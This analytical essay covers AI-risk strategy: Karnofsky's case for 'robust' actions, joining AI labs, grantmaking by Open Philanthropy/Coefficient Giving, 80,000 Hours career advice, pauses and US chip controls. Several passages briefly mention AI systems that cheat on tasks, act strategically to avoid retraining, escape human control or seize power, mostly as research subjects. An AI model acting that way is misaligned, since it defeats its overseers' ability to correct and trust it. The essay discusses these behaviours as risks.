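In another footnote, he describes how he tried to limit the danger in his own series, though he doesn't claim to have got every trade-off right. He chose a title about a whole century because he expected it to excite the people he wanted to reach more than the people he was worried about. He discussed misaligned AI before how soon transformative AI might arrive, and he ended the series by warning against rushing to act. He accepted podcast invitations but didn't ask for them.

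He similarly advised others to explain that AI could harm the very people who build it, because this is the part of the message that makes rushing look foolish. He preferred that they do this through repeated conversations with people who know them rather than viral posts. The events of September 2026 are a partial counterexample. The surge of attention began when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced in a viral post that he was leaving Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. A short public message can evidently spread the fear as well as the excitement, though it is too early to know whether the attention will slow anything down.

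The fourth item also favors one frame over the other. The 2021 post asks for more people who take the caution frame seriously, especially in AI labs and governments. Someone who thinks alignment is easy, and that the real danger is an authoritarian country getting AI first, could reasonably object to filling democratic countries' labs with people inclined to slow down. Karnofsky could reply that he expected competition to get too much support by default, so more cautious people would restore some balance. He also asked only that these people see alignment as plausibly a real concern. This is a decent argument for the item, but it is weaker for people who don't share his judgment that caution is underrated.

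### Working inside AI companies

Putting concerned people inside AI companies is the hardest case, because the same post that recommends it lists starting an AI lab among the actions that could help or harm. People who join a lab to make it safer usually also help it compete. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025, and told 80,000 Hours that a company at the frontier can reduce risk in ways outsiders can't. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for its rivals to copy, try out policies that regulators could later require, and study the most capable models and report what they can do. If talented people prefer to work for responsible companies, its rivals will also have to behave better to recruit them.

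Critics often say that such a company makes everyone else go faster. Karnofsky replied that this would be a good objection if all the companies wanted to slow down and were only racing because the others were. He thought too many of them didn't believe in the risks, or didn't care, and would be delighted if Anthropic left. He expected that progress would slow slightly if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies. He would welcome the slowdown in itself, but thought losing safety-minded people would make the overall result worse.

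On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition argued the opposite in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its main charge is that Anthropic is racing to be the first to build AI systems that can improve themselves, while warning that such systems could escape human control. It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that suits it. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety organised the statement and announced it in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). According to Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026), the nonprofit pointed in particular to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause on its own if necessary.

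The signatories include Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about misaligned AI, and Geoffrey Irving, who started the team at OpenAI that applied RLHF to language models. They also include Guillaume Verdon, founder of a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 names within a week. A coalition this broad shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but its members can't all think the company is going too fast. The statement also doesn't discuss whether a worried researcher should take a job there.

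The dropped pledge is a more useful test of Karnofsky's case than the number of signatures. The argument for dropping it is that a company that pauses alone will fall behind while hardly reducing the overall risk. Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* replied in March 2026 that looser commitments speed up AI development, which gives every company a reason to loosen its commitments further. Karnofsky's reasoning supports Anthropic here, since he thinks most rivals would keep racing anyway. But the same reasoning would excuse almost any weakening of a safety rule if the rule makes the company lose its lead, and then it is hard to see what would make the company more careful than its rivals when it mattered.

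His reasoning also depends on the rivals' attitudes, which may have changed. If the company heads who called for a slowdown in September 2026 meant it, the race looks more like a coordination problem, which he said it wasn't, and Anthropic could do more good by pressing for an agreement than by keeping up. But company heads risk little by calling for a slowdown, and one well-funded company could spoil an agreement by refusing to join.

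Whether working at an AI company helps depends largely on the job. Someone who tests models for hidden deception probably adds less to the race than someone who trains more capable ones, although RLHF shows that safety work can become part of a product. It also matters whether employees keep their independence. Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon had concluded that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. People probably listened to him partly because he had spent three years doing research at the two companies. Karnofsky wanted concerned people inside labs so that they would be well placed to act once it was clearer what to do, and for some of them, acting may mean resigning.

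## What do 80,000 Hours and funders advise when few such actions are known?

A funder that wants to avoid doubtful projects still has to find others to fund. Luke Muehlhauser had this problem when he ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, meaning the laws, policies, norms and institutions that shape AI's effects on society. To choose grants, he needed intermediate goals, more specific than "reduce AI risk" but broader than a single project. In 2020, Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of such goals because its view of their likely effects kept changing. Muehlhauser noted that he ran into sign uncertainty, or doubt about whether an action would help or harm, more often in governance than Open Philanthropy did in its technical alignment grants.

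### Why there was so little to fund

By 2021, Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field. They disagreed about most things, including which goals would do more good than harm and whether faster AI progress would raise or lower the risk. He thought there might be even less agreement than a few years earlier, perhaps because the field had more experienced people and so more opinions.

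He described three bottlenecks, and each made the others harder to fix. Very few people shared his concern for the very long-run future (he guessed a few thousand worldwide), and fewer still had the skills for AI governance. He could have paid other people to pursue good goals, but he didn't know which goals were good. He might have learned this from more research, but it was hard to design useful projects for researchers who weren't thinking about the long run.

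Open Philanthropy therefore paid for research on how AI might develop and which goals would help. It also funded work on the few goals it had come to favour, such as finding better ways to be confident that an advanced AI system will work safely. The rest of the money went to scholarships, career advice, and training and advice for governments and companies. These priorities are close to the list Karnofsky published in 2021, but he worked at Open Philanthropy, so the match is not independent support for either.

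Muehlhauser hoped that such work would one day prove useful, as the research behind the Nunn-Lugar Act had. In 1991, two foundations funded a study of what might happen to Soviet nuclear weapons as the country fell apart. The researchers briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced a law later that year to help former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. By 2013, the programme had got rid of more than 7,600 warheads. This is an encouraging example of preparing expertise in advance, but hardly anyone doubted that securing loose warheads was good, whereas experts in AI governance could be ready to advise and still not know what to recommend.

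Muehlhauser warned people who wanted to do strategic research that several people, including him, had tried and that it wasn't clear they had much to show for it. One reader, who had helped governments plan for the long term, replied that hardly anyone had tried. He had seen few of the ordinary tools of long-term planning, such as scenario exercises or even a list of plausible goals, and several research groups had told him that nobody was doing this work. He had also found it fairly easy to name a goal he expected others to accept, namely that the people in charge of AI policy should be well equipped to make good decisions when the time came.

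Muehlhauser answered that people had done a fair amount of this work in private, and that it rarely convinced anyone who didn't already agree with it. Some critics thought even the goal of making governments smarter about AI was harmful, while others mainly thought it wouldn't make much difference. The second objection is a problem for the whole heuristic, because the actions nobody objects to may also matter least.

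The reader was probably right that the work was neglected. If most of it stayed private, outsiders could not check it or build on it, and its failure to persuade is weak evidence of what a larger public effort would achieve. But people may agree on a goal as broad as "well equipped" decision-makers only because it leaves the hard choices to someone else.

Open Philanthropy soon commissioned a more systematic attempt, a survey by the think tank Rethink Priorities, which MichaelA and MaxRa (2023) describe in *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. In October and November 2022, they wrote to 229 people they thought knowledgeable about the subject, and 107 replied. Respondents were asked how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 possible goals and what other goals they would add. They were also asked when they expected transformative AI, what their overall plan was for getting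 through its arrival, and how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was.

The public announcement contains no results. Readers had to request access to a separate folder and follow a policy on sharing its contents. In July 2023, MichaelA opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because his view of the risks and benefits had changed, but he kept the policy. The survey at least resolves the complaint that nobody had listed the options. But 53 goals is a long list, and a goal that most experts like could still turn out badly, especially if those experts have all read the same arguments.

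### What 80,000 Hours tells people to do

80,000 Hours is a British charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers, with a focus on AI risk. Its *AI policy and strategy research* discloses that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the charity's main funder. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were unconnected.

In 2021, 80,000 Hours told people entering AI policy to spend their first few years learning about the issues and how government works, meeting people and doing research. It advised against pushing for a specific proposal at that stage, because it is easy to make things worse by accident. "Call to Vigilance" gives similar advice, but 80,000 Hours was addressing people who had already chosen the field.

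Two years later, after ChatGPT had made AI a political subject, 80,000 Hours still wrote that "there's no roadmap here". It advised people early in their careers to build career capital, meaning skills, knowledge, contacts and credibility that would make them more useful later, instead of aiming for a particular job. It also said that well-meaning people could do harm by promoting one policy at the expense of a better one, describing the risks in a way that raises tension between countries, or setting a precedent that someone dangerous later exploits. In general, it advised people to rule out actions that might have a big negative effect, if possible, and to avoid steps that are hard to reverse.

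The current version of this advice is more specific about the risks. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* rates government work as more likely to do accidental harm than most other governance careers. Governments are powerful and slow to change course, so a bad law is harder to correct than a bad think-tank report. Someone could also tie AI safety to one political party, or give the impression that the risks are under control when they aren't. The article cites the American response to the opioid crisis as an example of legislation that missed its target. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018 that mostly dealt with prescriptions, but deaths kept rising through 2022 because of illegally made fentanyl.

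Despite the warning, 80,000 Hours recommends the job to people who are well suited to it. *Julian Gewirtz on the AI risks that actually scare Beijing* summarizes 80,000 Hours' review of national security careers and lists "a real risk of doing harm" among the drawbacks, for instance by lending legitimacy to dangerous uses of AI. So 80,000 Hours recommends jobs where people could do a lot of good or harm, not only actions that look good in every scenario. It asks people who take these jobs to be careful and to change course if things go wrong.

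That is reasonable if careful people can tell when things are going wrong, but 80,000 Hours itself doubts this. Its guide to policy research says that even after a policy has passed, it is usually hard to know whether it was good or bad overall. So people who plan to change course if they see evidence of harm may never see any.

Federal employees' accounts of their own influence make government work look safer. They told 80,000 Hours, for *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised 2023), that they had rarely made remarkably good things happen and had more often stopped policies that would have done unintended harm. 80,000 Hours couldn't check what they said, and people may exaggerate the harm they prevented. But if the pattern is real, a well-informed official can be useful without knowing the best policy, as long as they can spot a clearly bad one.

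It is hard to say how much of this comes from Karnofsky. The review of US government work doesn't cite him, though it also advises people to prepare when they don't know what will help. The 2023 review refers readers to Muehlhauser for policy ideas. On careers in general, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass* describes his perspective as "very different" from its own. He argued there that someone who excels at almost any skill will meet other very capable people and can influence them, even if the skill never leads to a job in the field. Both he and 80,000 Hours advise people to become good at something before they know exactly how they will use it.

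### Does career capital only postpone the choice?

One objection is that someone who spends years becoming influential must still decide what to do with the influence. If AI arrives soon, they will also have less time to use it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed with 80,000 Hours' advice on career capital in an interview with the organization.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person can either do work worth 1 unit a year now or prepare for three years and then do work worth 2 units a year. If the important decisions are spread over the next ten years, preparing is worth 14 units and starting now is worth 10. If they are over in five years, preparing is worth 4 units and starting now is worth 5. Preparing is worth more when there are more than six years left.

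Suppose the person isn't sure whether the work available today helps or harms, and this halves its expected value. Preparing is then better if more than four years are left, provided it is clearer by the end of the three years which work helps. This uncertainty is therefore a good reason to build career capital, but it becomes a weaker one as useful work gets easier to identify, and it is no reason at all if the person finishes preparing without a better idea of what helps.

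Much of a career's value may also come from a few moments, so someone who expects such a moment should focus mainly on being ready before it comes. 80,000 Hours argued in its November 2025 guide, *The US AI policy landscape*, that chances to change policy often open suddenly and that people who only start preparing then may be too late. When COVID-19 struck, long-time biosecurity specialists quickly became trusted advisers. In AI, researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, began studying export controls in 2019, when few policymakers were interested, so they were ready to testify to Congress when interest grew.

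In the same guide, 80,000 Hours adjusts its advice for people who expect the key decisions within three to five years. It suggests they start working on AI earlier while still building career capital, perhaps as congressional staff, a job that often requires only a bachelor's degree. A strong performer can go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years, while a PhD can take six or more, and 80,000 Hours generally advises against one for a policy career. People who are confident that human-level AI is fairly likely by 2027 are a partial exception to its case for building career capital. It also thinks people more often overestimate than underestimate how long it takes to become useful.

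That exception covers more people now. In autumn 2026, Robert Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, noted that many technical staff at AI companies thought AI could take over AI research entirely as early as 2027, or else in 2028 or 2029. On that view, someone who spends three years preparing could miss most of the decisions. A former adviser at 80,000 Hours now thinks many driven people can move into AI safety within three months, which makes the choice less stark.

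Building career capital also has effects in the meantime. In 2023, 80,000 Hours suggested a technical job at an AI company as one way to gain expertise, but such a job may also speed up the company's research. The objection therefore applies most strongly to people who take a job of doubtful value now to gain influence later, and much less to someone who learns how Congress works while helping to write a sensible bill.

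### How the options grew

In 2020 Open Philanthropy had no list of goals, but in 2023 Muehlhauser published 12 tentative ideas for US policy. 80,000 Hours cited them when it suggested that parts of the field might be starting to agree on some proposals. Also in 2023, Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he was interested in safety standards for AI partly because the case for them held "no matter what risk you're worried about". In *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century*, published in January 2024, he recalled that about two years earlier he had written that concrete ways to help were hard to name. "That's changing", he added, and pointed to jobs at established organisations that were open to people with little background in AI.

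In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), Berger and Oehlsen divided Open Philanthropy's AI grants into three groups. Some pay for visibility, such as tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological research. Others pay for safeguards, from methods that detect bad behaviour to laws that make large developers adopt safety practices. The rest pay for capacity, meaning fellowships, career programmes and institutions. In 2020, much of the money went to people who might one day work out what to do, but by 2025 the funder could also pay for specific tests and protections.

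Much of the change is due to AI itself. Researchers once had to argue about hypothetical systems that cheat on their tasks or act strategically to avoid retraining, and can now study real ones. But the funder also became more willing to act while experts disagreed. Berger and Oehlsen still saw "substantial uncertainty" about how policies would affect the risks, and planned to try several approaches and learn from the results. They even fund both sides of some disputes, which can produce useful evidence when the funder doesn't know who is right. One group they supported found that language models could help people with little laboratory training develop new pathogens, while another found that the models of the time did not substantially raise the risk of a biological attack.

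Karnofsky was more optimistic. He told Wiblin in July 2025 that people no longer had to be theorists or policy specialists to help, because there was now plenty of well-defined work for people with other skills. Much of this work also has clear feedback, so people can tell whether they have solved the problem they are working on. This is an improvement, but it doesn't resolve Muehlhauser's concern. An engineer can know that a new safety test works without knowing whether companies will use it to make AI safer or to justify releasing a dangerous model.

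In the same interview, Karnofsky compared AI to farm animal welfare. Open Philanthropy had funded campaigns that asked companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and he thought these had changed more than efforts to pass laws could have, because meeting the demands cost companies little. Companies kept perhaps half or more of their pledges. He wanted people to look for AI safety measures that also cost little, so that a company can adopt them without falling behind.

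Such measures fit the idea of a robust action well. They reduce the danger that worries people in the caution frame, and require little sacrifice from those who mainly care who wins. But he admitted that the aim was only to make the situation better, not to make it good. Measures that require so little could also lead people to think the risks are under control, which 80,000 Hours says is one of the ways people do harm.

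By late 2026, the main shortage was people. In 80,000 Hours' *Luke Muehlhauser on the most important AI safety work nobody is doing*, Muehlhauser names organisations he wants to exist, including some to investigate AI accidents and others to check companies' safety claims. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* calls for people to found them, offering first grants of $200,000 to $2 million without requiring early results. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety within several years, and says a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. Recruitment posts can be expected to stress how important their jobs are, but the change since 2021 is still large. People are still scarce, but Muehlhauser's doubts about which goals to fund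 no longer seem to hold up as much spending.

Some people now describe actions that Karnofsky left off his list as "robust". In a debate for 80,000 Hours, the researcher Tom Davidson called pausing AI development "a pretty robustly good thing to do". He is especially worried that a small group will use AI to seize power, and his opponent, Katja Grace, is more worried that AI itself will seize it, but both favoured slowing down. However, they compared only those two dangers. Someone who expects alignment to be easy and fears that a dictatorship would ignore a pause would not consider pausing robustly good.

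Davidson also thought the design of a pause mattered. A pause that let a president approve new models one at a time could help that president take control, so he suggested making approval depend on outside auditors whom the president can't fire. Whether a pause is robustly helpful therefore depends on details such as who approves new models.

### The US lead over China

Berger and Oehlsen think it is "very important" that democracies keep their advantage in AI over authoritarian countries. After the midterm elections in November 2026, 80,000 Hours published Wiblin's list of measures that already had support from both parties in Congress. The measures included making companies protect their models from theft, protecting whistleblowers, and restoring limits on exports of AI chips to China.

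Protection against theft is the easiest to defend, because people in the competition frame don't want a rival to steal the best models, and people in the caution frame don't want dangerous models to spread to careless developers. It is also a fairly good example of a low-regret policy, one that has little downside or is still useful if the risk it prepares for never appears. Companies already have commercial reasons to guard their work.

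Chip controls are a harder case. They aim to extend the American lead, so they appeal to anyone who mainly cares which country gets powerful AI first, but a cautious person could support them too. Luisa Rodriguez, another host at 80,000 Hours, argued that Chinese companies keep up partly by renting American chips abroad, smuggling them and copying American models. If the US stopped this, it could take the time to test new models properly and hold back the unsafe ones.

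But a lead provides extra time only if someone uses it to slow down. If American companies treat it as a reason to go faster, the controls make the race more hostile and no more careful. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had shaped Beijing's thinking about AI risk more than any other recent event, and had increased its long-standing fear of American cyber power. That fear might make China more interested in a deal, or more determined to catch up. Gewirtz thought China would take American concern about AI more seriously if the US regulated its own companies, because the US would be giving something up to do so.

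Someone in the caution frame could therefore reasonably call the controls harmful, at least without rules that make American companies use the extra time for safety. Support from both parties doesn't show otherwise, since both may be thinking mainly about competition.

Work on verifying an agreement is easier for both sides to accept. Tom Milton, whose company builds tools to check what AI chips are doing, told 80,000 Hours that if the US and China agreed to pause training next month, the only way to prove it would be to shut down whole data centres. With better tools, they could keep running existing models while showing that they weren't training new ones. He estimates that only about 50 engineers worldwide work on this. The tools would help a cautious government pause training without shutting down its data centres, and would let a suspicious one check that its rival had stopped.
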